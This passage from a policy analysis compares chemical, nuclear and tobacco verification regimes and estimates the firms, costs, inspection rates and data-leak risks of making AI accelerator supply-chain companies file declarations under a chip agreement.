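At the 2025 rate, the OPCW would need about five years to visit every Schedule 2 site once, 34 years for the other chemical production facilities and 37 for the Schedule 3 sites. Inspectors made more visits a year before the pandemic than in 2025. They made 241 a year from 2015 to 2019, then 82 in 2020 and 80 in 2021, during the pandemic. The OPCW planned 210 visits for 2026, but its Director-General warned in March 2026 that travel costs, security and restrictions in several countries might prevent it from completing them. It plans to return to 241 in 2027.

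A computer program randomly selects Schedule 3 sites and other facilities for inspection. The treaty lets the OPCW weight the selection by geography, by what it knows about each site and, for the other facilities, by states' proposals. Since 2014, the OPCW has also treated a site with several kinds of plant as already inspected if inspectors have visited any of them, which lowers the site's chance of a second visit.

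Each country also has an annual cap of three inspections plus 5% of its declared Schedule 3 and other sites, up to a maximum of 20, which it reaches at 340 sites. A country with 1,000 sites would therefore wait at least 50 years for inspectors to visit them all, and declaring another hundred would not raise its annual limit. If an agreement on chips copied this formula, the countries with the most factories would have the smallest share of them inspected each year.

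Inspectors give at least 120 hours' notice before visiting one of the other facilities. They need the state's agreement to stay longer than 24 hours or to see records. Five days' notice does limited harm at a chemical plant, because reactors are hard to move and residues are hard to clean away completely, but a server assembler could move several pallets of accelerators off site by lorry in that time.

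These visits improve the declarations. In 2024 inspectors recommended adding further information to the declaration in 108 of the 200 cases, and found issues that needed more attention in 11. They also arrived at three facilities that were not subject to inspection, because of errors in the declarations. None of the visits ended with an "uncertainty", the OPCW's term for a doubt about compliance that inspectors couldn't settle. Errors on more than half the forms would be a serious problem for a count of accelerators, but they matter less here because the inspectors' main purpose is to confirm that a plant isn't making Schedule 1 chemicals.

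A Schedule 3 plant resembles a package substrate maker. Each makes a commercial product that a forbidden programme would need but that many customers buy for other purposes. The other chemical production facilities are more like test houses and contract manufacturers that own suitable machines but have no accelerator orders. None of the proposed AI agreements clearly requires these firms to make declarations, although such a firm could start handling accelerators within months.

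Random inspections would reveal less about substrate plants than they do about chemical plants. If inspectors find no nerve agent at a chemical plant, that is decent evidence about that plant on that day. Finding no hidden accelerator substrates at a substrate plant would be very weak evidence, because the plant is supposed to make substrates and inspectors need to establish how many it shipped last quarter. An agreement on chips could rely on inspecting a few plants only if it had good figures from the rest.

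Syria, which joined the convention in 2013, shows that a state can leave things out of its declaration. The OPCW reports that over 100 locations may have played a part in the former government's chemical weapons programme, that inspectors had visited 20 of them since March 2025, and that Syria could have been required to declare at least two of these. In interviews, experts who had worked for the old government disclosed 75 undeclared cylinders. When inspectors reached the military base in January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said that they had reportedly been destroyed at a scrapyard the previous month, and inspectors found components there that may have belonged to them. The new authorities are investigating. An inspector would face much the same problem if a packaging plant claimed to have crushed 10,000 rejects last month without a witness.

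### Why importers' and exporters' figures don't match

Each year, every state reports to the OPCW its total trade in each Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemical with each partner country. The OPCW compares the exporter's total with the importer's and records a "transfer discrepancy" when the gap is larger than the threshold for declaring the chemical. That threshold is 30 tonnes for Schedule 3 and between one kilogram and one tonne for Schedule 2.

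For 2023, states declared 1,613 transfers, of which 807 were above the threshold. OPCW found discrepancies in 567 of the 807 (70%), involving 89 states. Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022) gives similar figures for 2019, with discrepancies in 581 of 817 transfers (71%), and describes the rates in earlier years as consistent with that.

Most of these gaps can be explained without assuming deception. The OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022) lists the usual causes, and most of them have an obvious equivalent in chip declarations.

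| Cause | In chemical declarations | A likely equivalent for chips |
|---|---|---|
| Typing and units | Some countries read "1,500 tonnes" as one and a half | One firm reports test runs and the next reports chips |
| Wrong product | An exporter lists one chemical as another | A substrate maker and its customer use different part numbers |
| Mixtures | One state counts the whole mixture, the other only the listed chemical in it | One firm counts boards and the next counts the accelerators on them |
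| Year-end shipments | Goods leave in December and arrive in January | Goods cross the end of a quarter |
| Thresholds | Small exporters don't report, but the importing state counts their goods | Small dealers are exempt, but their customers file |
| Transit | The exporter names a country the goods only passed through | The form names a freight warehouse |

One of the OPCW's worked examples concerns two Schedule 3 chemicals. State A declares that it exported 55 tonnes of the first to State B, while State B declares imports of only 20 tonnes. The gap of 35 tonnes is a discrepancy. State A then checks its records and finds that 20 of the 55 tonnes were the second chemical. The corrected gap of 15 tonnes is still unexplained, but it is below the threshold, so the OPCW no longer treats it as a discrepancy.

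In another example, two states' declarations differ even though each state applies its own reporting threshold honestly. State A requires reports only from exporters whose individual sales of a Schedule 2 chemical reach its threshold, and it declares exports of 1.2 tonnes. State B declares imports of 2.6 tonnes. The other 1.4 tonnes came from exporters too small to report. An agreement would create the same kind of gap if it exempted small server integrators but required their suppliers and customers to file.

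The number of discrepancies overstates the number of mistakes. A shipment that crosses the new year can produce two discrepancies, one in each year's figures. The guidance also describes a single 58-tonne sale of a mixture that produces three discrepancies because the exporter lists it under the mixture's code and the importer lists its two components. But the count leaves out gaps below the thresholds, so two states could differ by 29 tonnes on a Schedule 3 chemical every year without being counted.

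States have long tried to fix mismatches between declared imports and exports. In 2002 they agreed on how to add up national totals, and the UK government's *Aggregate National Data Electronic Declarations for Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals* explains that British importers and exporters must now report whatever the volume. A 2008 decision defined imports and exports by the physical movement of goods, so a change of ownership on paper doesn't count. By 2017 the most common causes of mismatches were still differences in how states applied these decisions and collected their data, according to OPCW's *Survey on the Implementation of National Measures* (2017).

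The same survey asked states whether they had adopted new customs codes for the 33 most traded chemicals, which took effect that January. Before then, customs officers saw only a broad category that included many other substances. The codes are an improvement, but some of the 33 still share a code. For example, ethyldiethanolamine and methyldiethanolamine both fall under 2922.17. Judging by Stimson's figures for 2019 and the OPCW's for 2023, neither the codes nor the later guidance seems to have had much effect on the overall rate.

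When the OPCW writes to two states about a discrepancy, each can amend its declaration through a standard form or choose "not identified", meaning that it has checked and stands by its figure. If both choose "not identified", the discrepancy remains. The OPCW says it continues to follow up discrepancies with states but does not say how many it resolved in 2024. A real diversion would be one among more than 500 discrepancies a year, most of them innocent.

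The result is very different for Schedule 1 chemicals. States declared 29 transfers for 2023, and both sender and recipient had notified and declared 28 of them. The sample is tiny, and states had strong reasons to be careful with nerve agents, but the procedure also differs. The convention requires both states to notify the OPCW at least 30 days before each Schedule 1 transfer, so they are describing a single shipment that both already know about. For Schedule 3, two officials in different countries each add up a year's trade from whatever forms their companies sent in.

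The Schedule 1 procedure can work for accelerators, even at volumes closer to those of Schedule 3, because each accelerator has its own serial number. If a test house and an assembler match serial numbers, they don't need to agree on weight, concentration or the definition of a year. Substrates may not have individual numbers, but a shared number for each shipment would give their makers and buyers some of the same benefit.

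Declarations of ABF film would still resemble those of chemicals. Ajinomoto would declare film by area, a substrate maker might record it in rolls or panels, and both would have stock in transit. Substrate makers in several countries would also apply their own rules to trial material and waste. Anyone comparing film declarations should expect many mismatches in the first years and not treat each one as a sign of cheating.

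Quarterly reporting would create its own problem with goods in transit. If a plant ships a million units evenly over a 90-day quarter and each spends five days on the road, about 56,000 are in transit at any moment. Most of these cancel out against the units in transit when the quarter began, but not if the plant ships heavily in the last week to meet a sales target, as electronics firms often do. Including each batch's shipping date in the declaration would remove the problem and cost the firm almost nothing.

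The OPCW also compares only trade between countries, so it leaves out Schedule 3 chemicals that one company sells to another in the same country. In chip production, national import and export totals would miss some of the most useful transfers, such as the packages TSMC sends to KYEC, since both companies have plants in Taiwan. An agreement would therefore need the firms' own records of each delivery.

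In December 2026, Indian Chemical News' *OPCW launches KYC guidelines to prevent diversion of chemicals for illicit use* (2026) reported that the OPCW had published guidelines to help chemical firms recognise suspicious buyers. The guidelines are "indicative", so firms don't have to follow them. They address a weakness that better totals would not fix. When a front company buys openly, the seller's and buyer's figures can agree, as TSMC's and Sophgo's presumably would have.

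### Component makers in nuclear safeguards

Before 1991, the IAEA mainly checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared. After the Gulf War, its inspectors discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Iraq had bought parts, materials and machine tools for it from companies in several Western countries, and neither the companies nor their governments had a duty to tell the IAEA. The IAEA's board endorsed voluntary reports of certain exports in 1993, and in 1997 it approved the Model Additional Protocol, which makes such reports compulsory for the states that accept it. More than 140 states have done so.

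Article 2.a.(iv) of the protocol requires a state to describe "the scale of operations" at each location that carries out any of the 15 activities in Annex I. These include manufacturing rotor tubes for gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, and constructing hot cells, the shielded rooms in which workers handle highly radioactive material. A workshop can therefore fall under the protocol even if it never has any uranium on its premises. The state updates the description every year.

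Annex II covers exports of finished equipment and some special materials, such as heavy water and nuclear-grade graphite. Every quarter, the exporting state reports what it sent, how much, when, and where the recipient intends to use it. The importing state files no routine report, but it must confirm the exporter's information within 60 days if the IAEA asks. This avoids the many discrepancies seen in the chemical system, but nobody notices an error in a report unless the IAEA has some reason to ask about it.

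Under Article 4, the IAEA shall not "mechanistically or systematically" seek to verify these declarations, but inspectors can ask to visit a component workshop, usually with 24 hours' notice, to resolve a question or an inconsistency. If the state can't give them access, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy them some other way.

Among the outer firms, the makers of substrates and interposers are the most like makers of centrifuge rotor tubes. An accelerator's substrate, like a rotor tube, is a specialised part that contains none of the controlled product. The export reports more closely resemble a list of where Eternal Precision Mechanics sends its vacuum presses or where Advantest sends its testers.

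The IAEA keeps most declarations confidential, so outsiders can't count how often one has exposed something. South Korea is the best-known success for the protocol as a whole. In 2004, as it submitted its first declarations, the country disclosed that scientists had used lasers to enrich about 200 milligrams of uranium in 2000. The experiments came to light because the government had to collect information from its research institutes for the declarations. However, the case involved undeclared research rather than a component maker's form.

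A Malaysian case from the same period is less encouraging. In October 2003, American and European authorities intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Scomi Precision Engineering, a Malaysian firm, had made the parts for the network of the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan, but said it thought they were for the oil and gas industry. Malaysia had no Additional Protocol in force, so no declaration was required.

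Even with a protocol in force, the firm might not have appeared in Malaysia's list of workshops. Annex I covers the manufacture of rotor tubes and the assembly of centrifuges, while Malaysian police described the firm's products as casings, pumps and other parts. Malaysia would have had to report exports of some of these under Annex II, but could have done so only if an official had recognised them. If the firm really did not know what the parts were for, it had the same difficulty that a foundry would have with a silicon bridge whose purpose its customer had not explained.

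Iraq's purchases show another limit. Annex II covers equipment specially designed or prepared for nuclear use. It leaves out most dual-use goods, such as machine tools that can shape a rotor tube or a car part. Supplier states control many of these goods through export licences, but the protocol doesn't require them to report the sales to the IAEA. A similar rule for chip production would cover the substrate, which fits one package, but not the film, which could end up in a PC.

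The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran took component declarations much further. Iran agreed to give the IAEA an inventory of all its rotor tubes and bellows, the flexible joints in some rotors. Inspectors could count and number every one, including those inside finished centrifuges, and track them with cameras and seals. This arrangement is the closest nuclear precedent for a register of AI accelerators. Iran stopped applying these measures in February 2021, and the IAEA has since reported that it lost continuity of knowledge about the production and stock of centrifuges, rotors and bellows. Once inspectors had missed enough months of production, they could not determine how many other parts existed by recounting the ones Iran chose to present.

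Iran made its own centrifuge rotors and kept the records itself. A gap in a register of accelerators would be easier to fill, because more than one company keeps the numbers. If a packaging plant shut out inspectors for a year, they could still get the foundry's list of the dies it had sent there, provided the foundry was in a cooperative country.

The protocol is a better model for finding unknown factories than for checking the output of known ones. A centrifuge enriches uranium for years, so finding one undeclared shipment of rotor tubes can expose a whole plant before it produces enough for a bomb. An undeclared box of substrates becomes only one box of accelerators, so inspectors would need to notice many such boxes, or very large ones. An annual description of a plant's scale of operations would be too coarse to reveal them.

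### Filter material and the tobacco protocol

The Protocol to Eliminate Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products, in force since 2018, deals with illegal cigarette factories and with legal cigarettes that smugglers divert to avoid tax. Article 6 requires states to license, or control in an equivalent way, anyone who makes, imports or exports tobacco products or the machines that make them. The requirement does not cover filters, paper and other materials.

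The tobacco protocol instead postponed the decision on inputs. Article 6.5 requires the parties to have research done into whether any "key inputs" exist that are essential to making tobacco products, are identifiable, and can be effectively controlled. The parties must then consider appropriate action based on the findings, but they don't have to control anything. The unwritten annex on "key inputs" in the draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues could start from the same three tests.

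The usual candidate is cellulose acetate tow, the bundle of fine fibres inside most cigarette filters. A few chemical companies, including Celanese, Eastman and Daicel, make nearly all of it. It is easy to recognise and has few other large uses. An illegal factory needs it to make cigarettes that look like a famous brand, but could avoid it by selling unfiltered cigarettes or using another filter material.

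Of the firms in the accelerator chain, Ajinomoto is the most like a tow maker. Both sell a specialised material in bulk to many factories, and because their markets are concentrated, they look like convenient places to count from. The arithmetic is also similar. If a filter contains 0.13 grams of tow, an illegal factory that makes a billion cigarettes a year needs 130 tonnes. The world smokes roughly five trillion cigarettes a year, which would take 650,000 tonnes if all had filters, so the factory uses about 0.02% of the total, too little for a global balance of tow to reveal. A delivery of 130 tonnes to a company with no cigarette licence might reveal the factory, and a tow maker could find that delivery using only its order book.

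ABF film passes the first test for most current accelerators but would do badly on the third, because the total amount of film is a poor guide to the number of chips. Package substrates do better on all three tests. Most designs need one, the part number identifies it, and an inspector can compare the substrate maker's deliveries with the packaging plant's receipts. But if CoWoP removed the substrate from some accelerators, the substrate would fail the first test for them because it would no longer be essential, just as tow isn't essential to an unfiltered cigarette.

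The analogy with cigarettes fails because AI accelerators are worth far more and last far longer. Cigarettes cost a few cents each to make, but a smuggler can profit from a container of them, and the evidence is gone within weeks because they are smoked. An accelerator costs tens of thousands of dollars and may run for five years or more in a building that inspectors can enter.

Article 8 of the tobacco protocol requires a unique, secure marking on every packet. Officials who scan it should be able to find out where and when the factory made the packet and which market it was meant for. This helps them trace legal cigarettes that have left their intended route. Illegal factories don't apply valid markings, so officials have to find their packets in shops or lorries. Inspectors would have the same trouble with accelerators from a hidden packaging plant, but they would have years to find them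 and could check any in a declared data centre against the register.

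## The number of declarants, the cost and ways to reduce both

The core declarants are about ten firms with some 50 sites. Including every kind of outer firm would add about 340 more, of which about 300 would be small server integrators. The makers of film, substrates and interposers and the independent test houses would together add only about 16.

### Firms and sites

The table counts firms and sites separately because a firm can file one declaration for many sites, but inspectors have to visit each site. Figures marked "est." are rough estimates.

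| Group | Firms added | Sites added | Total firms | Total sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core declarants | 10 (est.) | 50 (est.) | 10 | 50 |
| ABF film maker | 1 | 5 (est.) | 11 | 55 |
| Makers of large server substrates | 7 | 20 (est.) | 18 | 75 |
| Separate interposer suppliers | 3 (est.) | 5 (est.) | 21 | 80 |
| Independent test houses | 5 (est.) | 15 (est.) | 26 | 95 |
| Large board, server and rack assemblers | 25 (est.) | 75 (est.) | 51 | 170 |
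| Small integrators | 300 (est.) | 300 (est.) | 351 | 470 |

The ten core firms are TSMC, Samsung, Intel and SMIC, which make logic chips; SK hynix and Micron, which make memory, as Samsung also does; and ASE, Amkor, Powertech and JCET, which package chips. The Singapore Economic Development Board's *Prices surge amid supply shortages* gives SK hynix 57% of the high-bandwidth memory market, Samsung 22% and Micron 21%. Those shares add up to 100%, so any Chinese makers were still too small to appear in the figures.

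The 50 core sites consist of just under 20 logic fabs, about ten memory plants and about 20 packaging plants. SK hynix alone will have three packaging hubs, in Icheon, Cheongju and Indiana, according to TrendForce. Wccftech reports that TSMC plans to equip seven fabs in Taiwan for advanced packaging.

These totals depend on what counts as a site. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* counts nine TSMC sites containing dozens of fabs. If every building had to file, TSMC could submit more declarations than all the substrate makers together. Filing once per campus would reduce that number, but goods could then move between buildings on the same campus without being declared.

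The core list is also growing. TSMC is building 25 chip and packaging plants this year, up from five or six a year previously (IntelliNews, *Taiwan's TSMC building 25 chip and packaging plants this year*, 2026). Not all 25 will handle accelerators, but one year of TSMC's construction could add as many sites as the whole substrate group. But new plants are also the cheapest places to install cameras and secure scrap rooms. Scher and colleagues point out that the IAEA already publishes guidelines for designing nuclear facilities that are easy to inspect.

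For substrates, the table uses the seven main suppliers of server substrates named in MarketPublishers' *Global ABF Substrates for Server & HPC Market Growth 2026-2032*. The *Global ABF Substrate Market Research Report 2026 (Status and Outlook)* lists 18 makers of ABF substrates of all kinds. The other 11 would add perhaps 20 sites but little output, because the five largest makers took about 72% of the industry's revenue in 2025, according to GII Research.

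The total in the table jumps twice, first with the large assemblers and again with the small integrators. The large assemblers add more sites than all the groups between them and the core declarants. Defining packaging and test plants by what they could do, instead of what they do now, would cause a third jump. SEMI's *Worldwide Assembly & Test Facility Database* (2026) covers more than 820 facilities run by over 300 companies, and more than 170 of the facilities name AI and high-performance computing among their markets. The table has about 35 packaging and test sites, so a duty on every plant that serves the AI market would multiply that number by about five, and a duty on every plant in the database by more than 20.

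The database gives each facility an identification number and lists its capabilities, so an inspecting body could still compare it with the declared sites and ask about any facilities missing from the declarations. It grew by more than 70 facilities in a year, so inspectors would need to buy each new edition.

### Paperwork and record systems

The US government has to estimate how much time its forms take. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supporting Statement for Chemical Weapons Convention Declaration and Report Handbook and Forms* (2025) estimates this for chemical declarations. The last two rows of the table come from the bureau's foundry rule.

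| Filing | Time for each | Number a year |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 chemicals | 10.6 hours | 2 |
| Schedule 2 chemicals | 11.9 hours | 64 |
| Schedule 3 chemicals | 2.5 hours | 86 |
| Other chemical production facilities | 5.3 hours | 363 |
| The same facilities, "No Changes" form | 5.1 hours | 129 |
| Foundry rule, licence application | 29.4 minutes | 375 extra |
| Foundry rule, other requests and reports | About 14 minutes | 1,704 extra |

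These figures rest on little evidence. The chemical estimates come from a field test with nine companies before the US programme began, and only two of them tried the Schedule 3 form. For Schedules 1 and 2, the bureau took the time per page from another form and multiplied it by the number of pages. The 14 minutes is an average, the foundry rule's 385 hours divided by its 1,704 submissions. In its April 2026 amendment, the Bureau of Industry and Security also gave 385 hours as the burden of approving 20 more chip designers, so it may have reused the number.

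All these estimates cover only form-filling. A foundry might type a report on a new customer in 14 minutes, but it first has to find out who owns the customer and whether the order makes sense. Firms also have to train staff, take legal advice and prepare for audits.

Form-filling alone would be cheap even for a long list. If 170 sites each filed every quarter and each form took 12 hours, they would spend about 8,200 hours a year, which would cost about $460,000 at the $56.52 an hour that the bureau uses. Including the small integrators would raise this to about $1.3 million, the price of a few dozen accelerators.

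Record systems would cost more. The bureau cites the US Office of Technology Assessment's finding that chemical declarations needed different information from what firms collected for their own management. Chip firms would be better placed, because substrate makers already bill by part number and server factories already scan serial numbers. They would still have to combine purchasing, production, scrap and shipping records into one balance. If that cost $200,000 a site, an invented figure, the total for the 170 larger sites would be $34 million before any declarations were filed. A small integrator that keeps its sales in a spreadsheet might need its first proper stock system.

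Shorter forms would save less time than their length suggests. The "No Changes" form replaces a three-page declaration with one page but saves only 0.2 hours, because the firm must collect the same information to know that nothing has changed. A larger saving requires excusing the firm from some of the counting.

### Inspection visits and false alarms

Suppose the inspecting body can make 100 visits a year. Using the site counts in the declarant table, it could visit the 50 core sites twice a year, 170 sites about once every 20 months, or all 470 sites about once every four years and eight months.

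The length of the list matters most for short violations. If inspectors choose 25 sites at random each quarter, a plant on a list of 50 has a 50% chance of a visit during the quarter in which it diverts accelerators. The chance falls to 15% on a list of 170 and 5% on a list of 470.

The body could visit core sites more often than the others. With 60 visits to core sites and 40 to the other 120 sites, it would reach each core site every ten months and each of the others every three years. This would still cut visits to core sites from 100 to 60.

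The budget could also grow. The US government spends an average of $24,731 hosting each chemical inspection, and firms report spending $11,928. At those rates, visiting all 170 sites twice a year would cost about $12.5 million, plus the inspectors' own salaries and travel. Member states could afford that, since it is about the price of 400 accelerators at $30,000 each. It may be harder to find enough inspectors who understand a packaging line and to persuade governments to admit them.

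An inspection takes a firm far more work than a form. The bureau puts the average at 577 hours per inspection, and its 21 inspections account for 77% of the programme's total burden, although firms made 675 filings. The 577-hour figure is probably too high, because it is based at least partly on mock inspections before the programme started. At the bureau's hourly rate, the $11,928 that firms report per inspection would pay for only about 211 hours. Even at 211 hours, an inspection takes as much time as about 18 Schedule 2 forms.

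False alarms use up visits too. At a false-alarm rate of 2.3% a quarter, inspectors would get about five false alarms a year with 50 sites, 16 with 170 and 43 with 470. If each led to one visit, inspectors with the longest list would spend nearly half their budget of 100 visits on honest firms. Serial numbers would reduce the problem at the later steps, but the mismatches in chemical trade suggest more alarms at first.

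### Leaks of customer and yield data

Leaks would probably harm firms more than paperwork would, because a rival could learn from a single leaked form what a customer plans to launch next year. Each declarant adds a set of figures that somebody could steal.

The US chemical system suggests who might see the declarations. Each firm sends its form to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which passes the details of each facility to the State Department and then to the OPCW. According to *The Chemical Weapons Convention Declaration and Report Handbook* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025), these details include confidential business information, and the OPCW gives certain types of information to other member states on request. US law also permits disclosure to some congressional committees and to law enforcement. The bureau can publish a firm's information if it decides that doing so is in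 the national interest, but it must notify the firm first.

The public can't obtain confidential data through freedom-of-information requests, unlawful disclosure carries penalties, and OPCW employees need a security clearance to see the data. These safeguards have apparently been enough for chemical makers, most of whose output figures soon go out of date and reveal little. A chip designer has more to fear, since the governments receiving the data may be funding its competitors.

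Yield is hard to protect because inspectors can calculate it from figures that look harmless. If a substrate maker reports delivering 1,060,000 substrates and the packaging plant reports a million good packages, anyone with both forms can estimate that the plant's yield is around 94% or 95%, even if neither form includes it. A thief who obtained the forms could make the same cross-checks as the inspectors, so the inspecting body can't solve this by leaving yield off the forms.

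A stolen form would also harm the supplier's customers. DIGITIMES reported in October 2026 that Nvidia and Tesla were investing a combined $2.8 billion in substrate capacity at Samsung Electro-Mechanics, so one form stolen from that company could expose information about both customers.

The inspecting body could limit the damage by comparing the forms itself and telling member states only whether the forms match. States that distrust the body might reject this, because they would have to accept its findings without seeing the numbers. A substrate order is much less sensitive a year later, so inspectors could also view current figures at the plant and take copies away only after the product has launched, although a diversion would then take longer to find.

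### Host states gained and lost

Core sites are mainly in Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and China. Including substrate makers would make Japan an important host country and add Austria and Malaysia. Including large assemblers would add countries such as Mexico and Thailand.

Each host country needs a law that obliges private firms to file, an office to receive the forms and officials to accompany inspectors. The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, passed the law implementing it in October 1998 and published the regulations in December 1999. Its declarations office needs three full-time employees. A country with two server factories would need nearly the same laws and regulations to collect far fewer forms.

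Some of these countries would be valuable members. Prosecutors describe smuggling routes through Malaysia, Thailand, Singapore and Indonesia. A government that licenses and inspects its own server factories would be better able to investigate a suspicious dealer. But a long list gives governments reasons to stay out. A country that wants factories could advertise that firms there don't have to declare, and assemblers could move much more easily than TSMC could.

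The choice of list also changes which countries bear most of the burden. SEMI counts more than 150 outsourced assembly and test facilities in China, plus about 45 that belong to chipmakers. China would have almost a quarter of the 820 sites if an agreement covered them all, whereas a list of core sites would fall most heavily on Taiwan. Chinese negotiators could object to the long list for this reason, and American negotiators might prefer it. Most governments don't recognise Taiwan as a state, so its plants would need a special arrangement under any list.

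### Alternatives to full declaration

The next table compares how many filings a year each arrangement would need, excluding the small integrators. It assumes that inspectors ask two suppliers of each packaging plant for confirmation every quarter, that accelerator boards come from 25 sites, and that there are five false alarms a year, each leading to questions for six firms.

| Arrangement | Full declarations | Other filings |
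|---|---|---|
| Core declarants only | 200 | None |
| All 170 sites declare | 680 | None |
| Core declarants report supplies received; suppliers confirm on request | 200 | 160 confirmations |
| Outer firms register and keep records | 200 | 120 registrations |
| Duties start above a threshold | Up to 680 | Proof of exemption |
| Board makers report serial numbers | 200 | 100 lists |
| Random tenth of outer sites declares each quarter | 248 | None |
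| Outer firms answer after an unexplained difference | 200 | About 30 answers |

**Deliveries listed by supplier.** The packaging plant would list how many substrates it received from each maker, and the inspecting body would ask some makers for their own figures. The plant should report substrates received, not purchased, because a chip designer may buy them and have them sent to the plant. The inspecting body should not mention the plant's figure in its request, or a busy clerk at the maker may just copy it.

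If a plant has ten suppliers and understates its deliveries from one of them, inspectors who check two suppliers at random every quarter have a 20% chance of finding the lie in a quarter and a 59% chance over a year. These checks would never reveal a supplier that the plant left off its form, or a hidden packaging plant that files no form. To catch those, the inspecting body would occasionally have to ask a supplier to list every delivery it made in the quarter. Suppliers would not have to file regularly and would keep most of their customer data in their own offices, but they would still need records good enough to answer the inspectors' questions.

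Under **registration with records for audit**, every outer firm would file a short annual form listing its owner, sites, main products and capacity, and keep detailed records for inspectors. The registry that Scher and Thiergart propose could serve as a model. The inspecting body would know whom to ask, and little secret data would leave the firm. But the inspecting body would not learn of a diversion until an audit, perhaps two years later, by which time the firm might have changed or lost the records.

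A cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that a computer calculates from a file, would make records harder to change unnoticed, because almost any change to the file gives a different code. Each firm could send the code every quarter and keep the file. An auditor could later check that the file was the original but not that it was true, so a smuggler who wrote false records from the start would pass.

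A minimum substrate size could exempt factories that make only PC substrates. MarketPublishers describes server substrates as more than four times the size of PC substrates, with over 20 layers. A threshold of 100 mm on a side would cover the newest accelerators but miss one on an 80 mm substrate with 18 layers. A threshold of 60 mm and 14 layers would cover both, along with many server processors and network chips. The lower threshold seems better, because exempting an accelerator does more harm than collecting some unnecessary forms.

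Designers can also get around a threshold by putting two smaller packages on a board instead of one large one, just as customers could stay below the 50-billion-transistor threshold in the earlier US foundry guidance. A performance limit would be closer to what an agreement is meant to control, but substrate makers would have to rely on their customers to report performance accurately.

Exemptions for small quantities need a yearly limit. The Semiconductor Industry Association suggested that if the US government kept some control over prototype wafers shared by several designs, it should exempt up to 600 bare dies or ten wafers per production run for each end user. One exempt run could hardly supply a data centre, but a customer could order several.

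Duties could also start in stages. Scher and colleagues consider an option in which existing data centres with over 100,000 H100-equivalent chips are declared first, and those with over 10,000 are declared 30 days later. They warn that stages give states more opportunities to hide chips. The same would be true of factories. If assemblers did not have to declare until the third year, a smuggler would have two years to build up a stock that no later declaration would record.

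Collecting serial numbers only from board makers would add about a dozen firms and produce a list of individual accelerators, but it would not show how many substrates or interposers went into them. It would miss packages that left before reaching a board, including those a packaging plant had falsely called scrap, and loose packages sold to an undeclared board maker. Board makers seldom know where the finished servers go.

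**Random sampling.** Every quarter, the inspecting body could choose a tenth of the outer sites at random and require full declarations from them. A firm that diverted chips in only one quarter would have a 10% chance of having to file for that quarter. A firm that did so in four consecutive quarters would have a 34% chance of having to file for at least one of them. All firms would still need complete records, since any of them could be chosen. Sampling would therefore mostly save form-filling, which is the cheapest part of the duty.

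Drawing sites separately would also prevent most of the cross-checks. If a substrate plant and a server factory each have a 10% chance of selection, both have to file in only 1% of quarters. The body should instead draw two of the 20 packaging plants and require all their suppliers and customers to declare. Every packaging plant would still have a 10% chance of selection, but inspectors would get a complete set of figures for each plant drawn.

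Outer firms could be required to file only when the core declarations don't add up. This would save the most regular work, but it depends on the core declarations revealing the problem. If TSMC left a batch out of its logic, interposer and package counts, the memory makers would be the main independent source. An extra 10,000 accelerators with eight stacks each would need 80,000 memory stacks, which should show up as an unexplained difference unless the plant could assign them to another product or to scrap. A front company that openly bought dies from a foundry might cause no difference, and a server resold after its first delivery would cause none.

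If substrate makers and test houses had never registered or kept records, a trigger would give inspectors only what those companies could reconstruct after the alarm. The two arrangements therefore work much better together than separately.

### The case for a short list and the case for a long one

The argument for a short list of declarants is that a few packaging plants handle every advanced accelerator. Inspectors working in those plants could count the substrates that enter, watch rejects being destroyed and record each package that leaves, so they would not need a substrate count from Ibiden or Unimicron. Scher and colleagues mention that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. Two at each of 20 packaging plants would be 40 people, though covering every shift would take several times as many.

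Arms control has precedents for stationing inspectors at factory exits. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union could continuously monitor the exits of certain former missile factories. They weighed vehicles large enough to carry a missile and X-rayed some of them. Accelerators fit in a suitcase, so inspectors at a packaging plant would have to check much smaller loads, but they would be looking for one kind of object in a few buildings.

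Declarations from a short list of firms could also start sooner, since they would need laws in fewer countries, and they would put fewer customer secrets at risk. With a long list, negotiators might spend years on definitions, such as what counts as an interposer, while uncounted chips left the packaging plants. The extra declarants would add little protection against a government that can tell all its firms what to write.

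Supporters of a long list of declarants would answer that resident inspectors are what TSMC and its customers are least likely to accept, because the inspectors would see yields, machines and unreleased products every day. If governments agree only to occasional visits, inspectors will depend on the packaging plant's own figures for most of the year, and one company does about 90% of the packaging. Declarations from seven substrate makers, with about 20 sites in total, would give inspectors a count from outside that company. This would add few declarants, and the cost would be trivial compared with the value of the chips.

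Timing also favours the long list. A firm that starts keeping records after an alarm can't recover the serial numbers it didn't record the year before. Designs and suppliers change quickly, so by the time a short list proves inadequate, many accelerators may already have left the factory without an independent record.

The disagreement over substrate makers therefore depends mostly on how much access inspectors have to packaging plants, because a second count is less useful when they can see more there. Assemblers' declarations are useful regardless of that access, since nobody at a packaging plant can see where a server goes. Scher and Thiergart's register of chip owners would collect locations from data centre operators, and they rate it as highly feasible within a year. For honest operators, the register would make many of the assemblers' addresses redundant. But an operator with a secret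 data centre would not register its chips, and the assembler's delivery record might be the only sign that they had arrived.
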